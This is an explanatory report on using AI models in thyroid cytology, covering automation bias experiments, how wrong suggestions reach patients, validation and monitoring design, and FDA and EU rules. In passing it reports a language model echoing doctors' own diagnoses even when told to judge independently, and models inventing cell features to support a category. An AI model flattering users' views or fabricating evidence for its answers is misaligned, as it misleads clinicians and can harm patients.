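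| Negative molecular test | "You don't have cancer." | "The test may have missed a cancer." | "Cancer is now less likely, but you still need follow-up." |

The alarming statement in the last row is true but leaves out how likely a missed cancer is. A number would help the patient if it came from her own clinic and the right test. The wording can also put a worrying result in proportion without dismissing it. In a sample answer that NYU Langone published about a high-risk ultrasound score, the patient learns that the risk is higher than for other scores, that many such nodules are still benign, and that an FNA is the best way to find out whether hers is.

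The 52-year-old patient with AUS could reasonably use a chatbot to learn what the term means, what a repeat FNA involves and what to ask at her appointment. If she asks whether she can skip the repeat, the chatbot needs facts that her report may not contain. Laboratories that already add ready-made comments to their reports could include a short explanation for patients that gives the subtype, the local risk of malignancy and the recommended next step. Those facts would be in the prompt when she pastes in her report.

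## How does a wrong suggestion become a wrong diagnosis?

A model's wrong suggestion can harm a patient only if somebody acts on it. The cytopathologist sees it first and can accept it, reject it or settle on a reading in between. The patient's doctor then acts on the signed report, usually without seeing the slide. In experiments, doctors resisted many wrong suggestions but also abandoned some correct readings, especially when the evidence for the model's suggestion seemed good. None of these experiments used thyroid samples, so the rates they found are only a rough guide to thyroid cytology.

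### Four routes to the patient

Suppose a model labels the 52-year-old patient's AUS sample benign and the cytopathologist agrees. The report will recommend follow-up instead of a repeat FNA, and the patient's ultrasound score of U3 isn't high enough to make her doctor doubt it. She doesn't have an operation, so there is no histology to reveal the mistake. If the nodule is cancer, she may not find out until it has grown.

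When a model calls a benign sample suspicious, the cytopathologist can look for abnormal nuclei and find none. But a cautious cytopathologist may still compromise on AUS, which can lead to a repeat FNA, a molecular test or even a lobectomy. If the cytopathologist accepts "suspicious", surgery becomes likely. The histology will show a benign nodule, but surgeons expect that after about a quarter of suspicious results, so one such case wouldn't suggest a fault in the model.

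A model can also assign a diagnostic category to a sample with too few cells to support one. Tralongo and colleagues warn that cystic samples, with many scavenger cells and few follicular cells, can inflate the AUS rate. Calling such a sample AUS may change little, because the usual next step is a repeat FNA. Calling it benign is worse because it cancels a repeat that would probably have produced usable material. The cytopathologist can prevent this by counting the cell groups on the whole slide.

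The hardest error to notice may be a correct category with invented supporting features. Suppose the model correctly classifies a sparse sample of microfollicles as AUS but wrongly adds that the nuclei have grooves. The cytopathologist agrees with the category, so she has little reason to check the description. If she leaves the grooves in the report, the subtype becomes AUS with nuclear atypia, and the associated risk of malignancy rises from 15–23% to 36–44%. A patient who needed a second sample could have a lobectomy instead.

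### How often do pathologists give up a correct reading?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over better evidence. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, measured it in 28 people who work with pathology samples. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which describes the same experiment, reports that 25 were pathologists and that just over half of the group had more than 15 years of experience.

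The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first on their own and then, two weeks later, after being shown an AI system's estimate. The system was very accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the rest. For half of the images in each round, the participants had a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it correctly placed the image above or below 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test.

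In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), a participant who had been right without help joined the AI system on the wrong side of the 25% line. In 29, the system helped correct a mistake. By this measure it did slightly more harm than good, yet the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both can be true because an estimate can get closer to the truth without crossing the 25% line, while a small shift near the line can make a correct answer wrong. Bethesda categories also depend on cutoffs like this one.

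The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI system was right, so the rate among people who were right at first and then saw a wrong suggestion must be higher. But some of the 38 reversals would probably have happened anyway. No comparison group read the images twice without help, and the experts in the study by Cibas and colleagues changed 17 to 40% of their own thyroid diagnoses on a second reading with no AI involved.

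The countdown didn't change the number of reversals (19 with it and 19 without), but it seemed to make them worse. The final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, later analysed how far the participants moved towards the AI system's estimate. They treated the final answer as a weighted average:

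final estimate = (1 − w) × own first estimate + w × AI estimate

A weight of 0 means the reader ignored the suggestion, and 1 means the reader copied it. On a closely related measure, the average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. If a cytopathologist estimates that 60% of the cells in a thyroid sample are in microfollicles and the software's estimate is 80%, a weight of 0.49 gives a combined estimate of 69.8%, which is AUS, while 0.55 gives 71%, which is follicular neoplasm. Nobody estimates that precisely, but near the 70% line a little extra deference can change the category. More experienced participants, and those who had been more confident in their unaided readings, relied on the system less.

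Assistance did more good in a French experiment. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight pathologists read 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without an image classifier, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The set included 39 cancers, which gave 312 cancer readings in each condition, and the pathologists recognized the cancer in about 258 without help and 277 with it. But in five of the assisted readings, the classifier missed the cancer and so did the pathologist, who recognized it when reading without help.

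Other experiments compared the effects of right and wrong advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* describes a study by Kiani and colleagues in which 11 pathologists distinguished two types of liver cancer. Correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3, and wrong advice multiplied them by 0.25. A pathologist who is normally right 90% of the time would be right about 70% of the time when given wrong advice.

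*Augmentation or erosion?*, by Dratsch and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measured trust in a supposed AI system rather than the effect of any real product.

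### When the advice comes from a language model

A language model can give reasons and cite sources for its answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how this affects doctors. In their study, 46 dermatology doctors answered written questions, then saw a language model's answers with the sources it cited. The doctors rated whether the sources supported each answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

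The doctors corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of their 521 correct answers to wrong ones, or about 4%. That 4% understates the risk from a wrong suggestion, because the model was also right about most of those 521 questions. In the 48 cases where the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor abandoned the correct answer 17 times (35%). Doctors who thought a source supported the model's wrong answer did so in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support.

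The doctors rated the sources themselves, so some may have thought the sources supported the answer because it had already persuaded them. Even so, the gap is a serious warning about invented features. In a suggestion such as "Suspicious for malignancy, with nuclear grooves and a pseudoinclusion", the features are the kind of evidence a cytopathologist would look for herself. If a model invented such features for thyroid cells, as Kukuljan and colleagues saw with blood cells, they could make a wrong category more convincing.

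In a randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

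In a trial with a stronger model, the suggestions helped far more often than they harmed. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave doctors difficult written cases of kidney disease. Doctors in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions. Their top three diagnoses included the right one in 25% of cases before they saw the suggestions and 58% after. They corrected 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 was right, and changed only one of 69 correct answers to a wrong one.

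Harm was low partly because GPT-5 was right in 77% of the cases on its own, so doctors who were already right would seldom have seen a wrong suggestion. The 69 correct answers appear to include every case where the doctor was already right, whether or not GPT-5 agreed, so the trial doesn't show how often doctors reject a wrong suggestion.

| Study | Readers and task | Correct first readings overturned | Wrong first readings corrected |
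|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues (2024) | 28 pathology staff, share of tumour cells | 38 (7% of 560 assisted readings) | 29 (5% of 560 assisted readings) |
| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues | 8 pathologists, cancers of the larynx | 5 in 312 assisted readings of cancers | Not reported |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 doctors, dermatology questions | 23 of 521 (17 of 48 when the model was wrong) | 110 of 215 |
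| Bentegeac and colleagues | 53 doctors, written kidney cases | 1 of 69 | 85 of 178 when the model was right |

These results suggest that assistance helps most when the model is right about many cases that the doctor gets wrong. The kidney trial had many such cases. In thyroid cytology, the general-purpose models of early 2025 matched the experts' category less than 30% of the time, so a cytopathologist using them would have gained little and had to reject many wrong suggestions.

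How the model helps also seems to matter. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases but instructed the model to compare its assessment with the doctor's and criticize both. Doctors scored 82 to 85% with this version and 75% with ordinary resources such as search engines. These doctors had more experience with chatbots than Goh's participants, which may explain part of the difference between the two trials.

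### Is a human in the loop enough?

A cytopathologist checking a model's suggestion may miss the same cancer the model missed, because slides that are difficult for one reader are often difficult for the other. If each missed 10% of cancers and their errors were unrelated, both would miss only 1% of cancers. Because they tend to struggle with the same slides, the actual share would probably be higher.

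The larynx experiment shows how far this can weaken the check. The classifier missed six of the 39 cancers, and eight pathologists read each slide. They missed the cancer in 19 of those 48 readings (40%), compared with about 6% for the cancers that the classifier got right. In 14 of the 19 misses, the pathologist had also missed the cancer when reading alone, so the main cause was probably the difficulty of the slides rather than automation bias. Four of the six slides showed tissue cut at an angle, one had crushed tissue, and one had cancer beneath a normal surface. AUS samples, with their sparse cells and mild changes, are likely to cause the same problem.

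Neither warnings nor explanations reliably prevent this. The classifier had marked all six of those slides as low confidence, but the less experienced pathologists still tended to follow it. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert but have not yet tested it. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when they could see a visual explanation of it.

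A second doctor may not catch the error. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. A thyroid surgeon can notice that a cytology report doesn't fit the ultrasound, but she can't tell from the report alone that the nuclear grooves it describes don't exist.

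Some evidence from real clinics suggests that doctors don't simply copy a model. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial of a chatbot for referrals to specialists, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors without it. However, a test for general differences between notes could easily miss an occasional wrong suggestion that a doctor accepted.

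A human check stops many errors, but it isn't a sufficient safeguard. Doctors also sometimes fail to adopt correct suggestions. In the kidney trial, they left 93 of their wrong answers uncorrected after GPT-5 had given them the right diagnosis.

### Before or after the first reading?

If a cytopathologist records a category before she sees the model's suggestion, the suggestion can't influence her first look at the cells. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of this order in *Who Goes First?*, with 19 veterinary radiologists and 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven radiologists saw the AI system's findings alongside each image, and eight saw them only after recording their own.

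The software displayed a red flag when its confidence in a finding reached 60%, so the researchers could compare findings just below and just above that threshold. Radiologists who saw the suggestions from the start reported 20% of the findings just below it and 48% of those just above. For radiologists who read the images before seeing the suggestions, the figures were 25% and 40%. Some increase is expected because findings above the threshold are more likely to be real, but the larger increase in the first group suggests that the flag influenced those radiologists.

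The table gives the radiologists' accuracy for findings on which experts usually agree.

| | AI system right | AI system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown with the image | 96% | 62% |
| Suggestion shown after a first reading | 94% | 66% |

Reading first seemed to make the radiologists slightly less likely to follow wrong advice, but also slightly less likely to benefit from right advice. These differences are small for a study with 19 participants. Those who read first took no longer, but they revised only 5% of the findings on which they and the system disagreed.

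In Everett and colleagues' trial, overall scores were about the same whether the doctor or the model answered first, but doctors who saw the model's opinion first did about nine percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. One reason may be that the model copied the doctors when it was given their answers along with the case. Its suggestions then included all three of their diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. This happened even though the researchers had told it to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view. A laboratory that wants a second opinion should therefore leave the cytopathologist's category out of the prompt.

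A wrong suggestion can still influence doctors who have already recorded their own answer. The dermatology doctors who gave way in 15 of 23 cases had all done so. In another experiment, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists also answered unaided first. Their accuracy then rose by 3% after correct advice and fell by 7% after wrong advice.

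The best evidence from routine pathology comes from prostate biopsies in English hospitals. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, had pathologists lock a first report before they saw the output of a commercial AI system. A colleague then reviewed important disagreements. This process changed 21 of 386 reports, and five of the changes could have affected treatment. The study can't show how many correct reports became wrong because of the system, since it had no independent reference standard for the changed reports.

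Even a report locked before the AI check may not be fully independent of it. One pathologist had noticed a tiny suspicious area and considered ordering a special stain, but recorded the case as benign because the AI check was still to come. The system flagged the area, and the final diagnosis was a low-grade cancer. If the system had missed it, the pathologist might never have ordered the stain.

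The extra work is also considerable. Colleagues reviewed more than a third of the cases under the study's rules, and one of the three hospitals managed only 11 cases before it dropped this stage for lack of time. When pathologists could instead consult the system whenever they liked, the share of cases needing special stains fell at all three hospitals, including from 39% to 24% at one.

For AUS and follicular neoplasm, reading the slide before seeing the model's suggestion seems the better choice. The possible gain from current models is small, and a recorded first reading at least shows when a suggestion has changed the category. Patients may prefer this order too. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants found AI more reassuring when the doctor used it after making an independent assessment.

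### One thousand aspirates

The harm depends on how many samples the model would move to another category and how often the cytopathologist would agree. Suppose that, of 1,000 aspirates, 650 are classified as benign and 100 as AUS. All 650 benign nodules are harmless, and 20 of the 100 AUS nodules are cancer.

If a selective model moves 21 AUS samples to benign and the cytopathologist accepts every change, the laboratory misses about 0.4 cancers (21 × 0.018), assuming the 1.8% cancer rate reported for the Duke classifier. It also spares nearly 21 people with harmless nodules further tests. If a less selective model moves 80 samples, with an assumed cancer rate of 15%, the laboratory misses 12 of the 20 cancers and spares 68 people. The first model spares about 54 people for each missed cancer, and the second spares fewer than six. Moving 80 AUS samples at random would miss 16 cancers, so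 the second model is only slightly better than chance.

The 1.8% rate is based on only 23 nodules, so the true rate could be around 15%. At that rate, even the cautious model would miss about three cancers.

If the laboratory also used a general-purpose model to flag suspicious samples, and that model had the 59% specificity of GPT-4o with its first prompt, it would flag 41% of the 650 benign samples, or about 267. This also assumes that the specificity applies to benign samples alone, although it was measured on a small set that included a few nondiagnostic samples and follicular neoplasms.

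The table shows what happens if the cytopathologist accepts 100%, 35% or 5% of the wrong suggestions. The 35% is the rate at which the dermatology doctors abandoned correct answers when the model was wrong. The 5% is a guess for a cytopathologist who finds most of these samples easy.

| Wrong suggestions accepted | Cancers missed, 21 AUS samples moved | Cancers missed, 80 AUS samples moved | Benign samples reported as suspicious |
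|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.4 | 12 | 267 |
| 35% | 0.1 | 4 | 93 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.6 | 13 |

Cytopathologists would probably accept a wrong suggestion of "benign" for a borderline sample more often than one of "suspicious" for an obviously benign sample, because the second should be easier to reject.

A missed cancer harms patients mainly by delaying treatment. Many thyroid cancers grow slowly enough that a follow-up scan may catch them in time, but some follicular and medullary cancers spread early. The risk is greater if the doctor relies on the benign result and arranges no follow-up.

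False alarms affect more people. If the cytopathologist compromises on AUS, the patient may have another needle biopsy, with more waiting and worry, and still not get an answer. In the Madrid series, 30% of repeat samples were AUS again or inadequate. If the report says "suspicious", a surgeon may remove half or nearly all of a healthy thyroid. Even removing half can injure the nerve that controls the voice, and some patients need thyroid hormone tablets afterwards.

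A laboratory would normally report about 30 of 1,000 samples as suspicious. If it accepted 5% of the model's false flags, it would add 13 harmless nodules to that category. If 74% of the original 30 were cancer, the share of cancers in the category would fall to about 52%, but surgeons and patients who looked up the category's cancer risk would still find 74%.

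## What should be shown before such a system is used, and who answers for it?

Before anyone uses a system's suggestions, a laboratory should test it on ordinary samples, including difficult ones. The test needs enough cancers to make a low miss rate believable, which for atypia of undetermined significance (AUS) probably means pooling cases from several hospitals. As of spring 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not authorized any software for reading thyroid cytology. The cytopathologist who signs a report answers for the diagnosis, but it is unsettled how far the laboratory and the developer share the blame when a model contributes to an error.

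### Fixing the task and the version

Before a laboratory uses a model to propose a Bethesda category from scanned slides, its staff should write down what the model receives, what it returns, who sees the answer and what that person may do with it. The description should be specific enough to test, such as "moves an AUS sample to benign if the estimated risk is below 3%" rather than "helps with AUS". The staff should also decide in advance how to count AUS, NIFTP and abstentions, so that they can't pick whichever rule gives the best score.

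The test plan should name the exact version of the model, the prompt, the settings, the stain, the scanner and any collection of reference cases that the software searches, because a change to any of these could change the answers. The provider of a hosted chatbot can replace the model without changing its name, so the laboratory needs a dated version that will remain available after the test.

### Consecutive cases and whole specimens

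The fairest test set is every thyroid sample a laboratory receives in a given period, including AUS and nondiagnostic ones. If the scanner can't focus on a slide, the case should still count as a failure, because a person would have to read it in routine use. Tralongo and colleagues recommend that laboratories set rules for focus checks, failed scans and the number of focal planes before using any model.

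Accuracy should be shown for the whole specimen. Su and colleagues warn that accuracy figures for patches, slides, specimens and patients are not interchangeable. If a nodule has four slides and only one contains abnormal cells, a model that calls all four benign is right about three slides but misses the patient's abnormal cells.

Several slides from one patient also carry less information than the same number from different patients. A standard correction is:

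effective sample size = number of slides / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of slides per patient and ρ is the correlation between results on slides from the same patient. With 300 slides, three per patient and a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is about 115. A study that treated all 300 as independent would report margins of error that were much too narrow.

### Nodules that stay in the neck

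A study that relies only on surgical results has verification bias, so investigators also have to follow nodules that are not removed. They can use repeat FNAs and several years of ultrasound scans. A stable scan doesn't prove that a nodule is benign, though, because many thyroid cancers grow slowly.

Losing patients to follow-up makes a model's error rate uncertain. Suppose a model reclassifies 60 AUS nodules as benign. Surgeons remove 10 of them for other reasons and find one cancer, another 35 look unchanged after three years, and 15 patients are lost to follow-up. If the unchanged nodules are all harmless, the cancer rate among the 60 is between 1.7% (if none of the lost patients has cancer) and 27% (if all 15 do). Both extremes are unlikely, but reporting only 1.7% would hide a large uncertainty. With three lost patients instead of 15, the upper figure would be 6.7%.

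### Comparisons, repeated queries and calibration

The investigators should compare the model with a program that always gives the same answer, and with at least two cytopathologists who read the same slides. It would also be useful to compare it with a simple formula that uses the patient's age, ultrasound score and original Bethesda category. If the model can't improve on that formula, the laboratory gains little from scanning the slides.

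A language model should be tested on each case several times because its answer can vary. If it gives its usual answer to a case 90% of the time, five runs will all give that answer only about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). A laboratory that plans to ask once should score single answers and report how often the category changes between runs. If it plans to take the majority of five answers, it should score the majority. Either way, testing 100 cancers five times each still gives a sample of only 100 cancers.

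To test calibration, the investigators group nodules by predicted risk and count the cancers in each group. If the model gives 200 nodules a risk of about 5%, about 10 should be cancer. If 24 are, the observed rate is 12%, and the model has underestimated the risk for that group.

Tralongo and colleagues want the probabilities and thresholds to reflect the local risk of malignancy. When cancer is more common in the training cases than in the clinic, a standard adjustment is:

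adjusted odds = model's odds × (local odds of cancer / odds of cancer in the training cases)

Suppose 40% of the nodules in the training data were cancer, but only 10% of the clinic's are, and the model gives a patient a 30% risk. Adjusted for the clinic's lower cancer rate, the risk is about 7%. This adjustment assumes that the model was well calibrated on its training mix and that cancers look the same in both places, so the laboratory has to check the adjusted figures against its own outcomes.

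### Readers first, then a silent run

A reader study shows how cytopathologists respond to the model's suggestions. As in the larynx experiment, cytopathologists read the same cases with and without the model, and the investigators count how often the readers abandon a correct reading as well as how often they fix a mistake. If the model is right 95% of the time, 100 cases would contain only five wrong suggestions, too few to measure automation bias. The investigators can add cases that the model gets wrong, but they should report these separately, because readers may become warier if they see many errors.

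Su and colleagues argue that a cytology system's usefulness should be shown by its effect on repeat samples, molecular tests and diagnostic surgery. A reader study can estimate these effects only if researchers also find out what each patient's doctor would do with the changed report.

In a silent run, the system processes every new sample, but the staff don't see its answers. This can expose problems that an archive study would miss, such as failed uploads, slow replies or a new batch of stain. Surgeons also decide without the model's influence, so its answers can't affect which nodules get a surgical result.

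The laboratory needs a rule for cases where the silent model flags a likely cancer but the signed report is benign. If nobody reviews these until the study ends, a patient could wait months for a repeat sample. Having a second cytopathologist check each one promptly would mean the run is no longer entirely silent, but this seems a reasonable compromise.

### How many cancers are enough?

A model with a true miss rate of 3% would still catch all the cancers in a test of 100 about 5% of the time (0.97 to the hundredth power). So a test with no misses among 100 cancers can't rule out a true miss rate of about 3%. When a test has no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence is approximately three divided by the number of cancers. The table gives the exact upper limits.

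| Cancers in the test | Cancers missed | Miss rate that the test can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 10.2% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

Cancers with an AUS result are hard to collect. If 10% of samples are AUS and 15% of those nodules are cancer, a laboratory needs about 6,700 samples to find 100 such cancers and 20,000 to find 300. The hospital in Łódź had only 60 known cancers among its AUS results in six years. A system that missed none of those 60 could still have a true miss rate of nearly 5%.

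Ultrasound software has the same problem. *AI tools expand in thyroid cancer diagnosis* (Cipriano, 2026) describes a test of Koios DS, an FDA-cleared program for thyroid ultrasound, on 28 indeterminate nodules. The program reduced the number that met the criteria for biopsy from 24 to 10, but missed one of the seven cancers. That is a miss rate of 14%, but with only seven cancers, the true rate could be as high as 50%.

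A patient whose AUS result is changed to benign needs to know a different figure, the share of cleared nodules that are cancer. If the aim is to show that this share is below 4%, the average for operated nodules with a benign result, 75 cleared nodules with no cancers would just be enough. A model that clears a fifth of AUS nodules would have to read 375 to clear that many. If 2% of the cleared nodules turned out to be cancer, the study would need about 300 cleared nodules, and therefore about 1,500 AUS nodules with reliable follow-up.

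### Groups that need their own results

An overall score can hide a serious weakness in a small group. If two of 100 cancers in a test are medullary, a model that misses both can still have a sensitivity of 98%. Cipriano (2026), in *AI in thyroid cancer care*, reports a review's warning that AI may underperform in less common subtypes of thyroid cancer. Su and colleagues report that one classifier's AUROC on frozen sections, which pathologists examine during surgery, fell from 0.986 to 0.946 when the test included less common types of lesion.

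The reasons in the table come largely from the pitfalls that Tralongo and colleagues list.

| Group | Why it needs separate results | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Oncocytic lesions | Oncocytes occur in thyroiditis, adenomas and carcinomas | Missed cancers and false alarms, with and without the patient's history |
| Thyroiditis | Inflamed cells can look malignant, and a lymphoma can look like thyroiditis | False alarms, and any missed lymphoma |
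| Cystic nodules | Samples often contain few follicular cells | How often the model assigns a diagnostic category to an inadequate sample |
| Children | Cancer is more common, and thresholds for surgery differ | Sensitivity, specificity and calibration for children alone |
| Rare cancers | Medullary cancer can look follicular, and poorly differentiated cancer may have only subtle changes | Every case individually, with the model's answer |

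A consecutive series from one hospital will contain too few rare cancers, so the investigators can add a collection of them from several hospitals, as long as they keep its results separate from the main score. If the investigators have no cases from children, the software should refuse children's samples. They should also report results separately for smears and liquid-based samples, and for each scanner, because accuracy can fall when a system moves to another laboratory.

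### What to watch after launch

Tralongo and colleagues recommend logging the model's suggestions and the patients' outcomes. To be useful, the log also needs the model version, the cytopathologist's first reading and the category in the signed report.

| Measure | What a change can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| AUS rate | A shift in the threshold that the model or the staff apply | Whether the new threshold is better |
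| Ratio of AUS to malignant results | AUS results growing faster than clear cancers | Cancers reported as benign |
| Risk of malignancy in each category | Cancers collecting in a lower category | Recent errors, or cancers in nodules that nobody removes |
| Overrides | Samples on which the model and the staff disagree | Whether agreement reflects accuracy or deference |
| Fixed test cases, run again after an update | Answers that changed with the new version | Errors on samples unlike the test cases |

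Some of these measures can improve while care gets worse. Suppose a laboratory has 100 AUS and 50 malignant results per 1,000 samples, and the staff follow the model's suggestion to call 40 of the AUS samples benign. The AUS rate falls from 10% to 6%, and the ratio of AUS to malignant results falls from 2 to 1.2. Both figures look better, even if six of the 40 nodules are cancer. The laboratory should keep a list of every sample changed to benign and arrange follow-up for those patients.

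The AUS rate also varies by chance. A laboratory with 500 samples a month and a true AUS rate of 10% will usually see monthly rates between about 7% and 13%, so one month at 12% is little evidence of a real change. A rate of 12% over a year of 6,000 samples would reflect a real change.

If cytopathologists override only 2% of the model's suggestions, the model may be excellent, or they may have stopped checking it. The laboratory can find out which by having them read a random sample of cases without the model and comparing the results.

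Before each update, the laboratory should run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the individual answers. Two versions that each get 240 of 300 cases right could still disagree on as many as 120.

### Decision support and devices under US rules

US law treats software for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, with an exception for some decision support. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, lists four conditions for the exception. The software must not analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic instrument. It must work with medical information such as reports and guidelines, and offer recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for those recommendations independently.

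FDA counts pathology images as medical images. The table applies its guidance to the main uses in thyroid cytology.

| Use | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Propose a category, or count cells, from slide images | Medical device |
| Draft a report with one suggested diagnosis from the cytopathologist's written findings | FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if the advice follows clinical guidelines and a professional reviews and finalizes the draft |
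| List the options after an AUS result for a doctor | Not a device if the doctor can check the basis of the list |
| Recommend a next step to a patient | Medical device |

In *FDA publishes guidance on AI and clinical support software*, the College of American Pathologists similarly expects most predictive AI in pathology to stay under FDA oversight, though there may be less enforcement for generative tools that don't analyse images.

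Language models may have trouble meeting the fourth condition. The FDA recommends telling the professional which inputs the software used, what is missing, how the developers validated it and which dated sources support the advice. In one of its examples, a program that lists follow-up options after a mammogram still counts as a device because the doctor can't tell which facts in the record influenced its recommendations. A chatbot that recommends a lobectomy without naming the guideline edition or the facts it relied on would probably fail this condition for the same reason.

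FDA oversight also depends partly on the purpose for which a company sells its software. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive described most generative AI tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". A cytopathologist who uploads photographs to a general-purpose chatbot may therefore be using a product that FDA has never reviewed for that task.

The College of American Pathologists' accreditation checklists make the laboratory director responsible for ensuring that staff properly validate or verify new methods, including AI, before using them for patients, according to the college's *CAP Response to HHS Health Sector AI RFI*.

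### Has FDA authorized a thyroid cytology system?

In *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Thyroid Cancer Diagnosis*, Cipriano reports, citing a review by Thomas and Tessler, that by spring 2026 the FDA had cleared six AI systems for thyroid ultrasound and none for thyroid cytology or histology images. Tessler guesses that cytology software will become routine before software that assesses lymph nodes, but wants evidence from trials that companies don't sponsor.

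A separate count in Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) found 51 authorized AI devices in pathology-related fields by 28 April. It listed only two under cytology. One is Hologic's system for cervical smears, and the other is actually a molecular test for infections. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists an update to the agency's register of AI devices on 4 September, so a laboratory should check the current register before buying a device.

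The FDA reviews slide-reading software as part of a diagnostic test that begins with the specimen. Innolitics notes that the authorization for Paige Prostate, which looks for cancer in prostate biopsies, specifies the scanners, magnification and staining. A thyroid system would probably need similar limits. It might also have to go through the FDA's route for new kinds of devices, since there is no thyroid cytology product to compare it with.

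Updates that significantly change a device normally need a new submission. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer specifies in advance what it will change and how it will test the result, and can then make those changes without another submission. Such a plan suits scheduled retraining better than it suits a general-purpose model that its provider may suddenly replace.

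As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service counted about 1,450 authorized AI devices, apparently none of them generative. FDA had given a "breakthrough" designation to one generative product for patients, made by RecovryAI. The designation can speed up a review but does not allow the company to sell the product.

On 18 August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The discussion paper's 26 questions cover risk, testing before launch, monitoring afterwards, the general-purpose models that developers build on, and AI agents. A company could file details of a general-purpose model with FDA, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that this wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use. A developer who built a thyroid product on that model would still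 have to show that the product was safe and effective.

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about generative AI devices before launch in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That would suit thyroid cytology poorly, because monitoring could take years to find a missed cancer. The comment period closed on 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports hundreds of submissions.

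### European rules

The EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation covers software that interprets patients' specimens. It places devices for diagnosing cancer in class C, the second-highest of four risk classes, so makers need a certificate from an independent body before selling them. The regulation also raised the requirements for clinical evidence and for surveillance after launch, as the pathology software company Techcyte notes in announcing approval of its slide-viewing platform.

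A certificate covers only the stated purpose, so approval of a viewing platform doesn't extend to every model a laboratory connects to it. Buyers should also look for the label "research use only", which rules out diagnostic use. AIxMed sells urine cytology software under that label and lists thyroid FNA as a future product.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already need independent approval under EU safety law, such as class C diagnostic software. The diagnostic-device rules apply in the meantime.

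### Who signs, and who pays for a mistake?

US federal laboratory rules, known as CLIA, require a qualified pathologist to review every non-gynaecological cytology preparation and the report to carry a signature that reflects this review, so a model can't sign a thyroid cytology report. Tralongo and colleagues also leave the final diagnosis to the cytopathologist, even in the future clinic they imagine, where software combines the ultrasound, cytology and molecular results.

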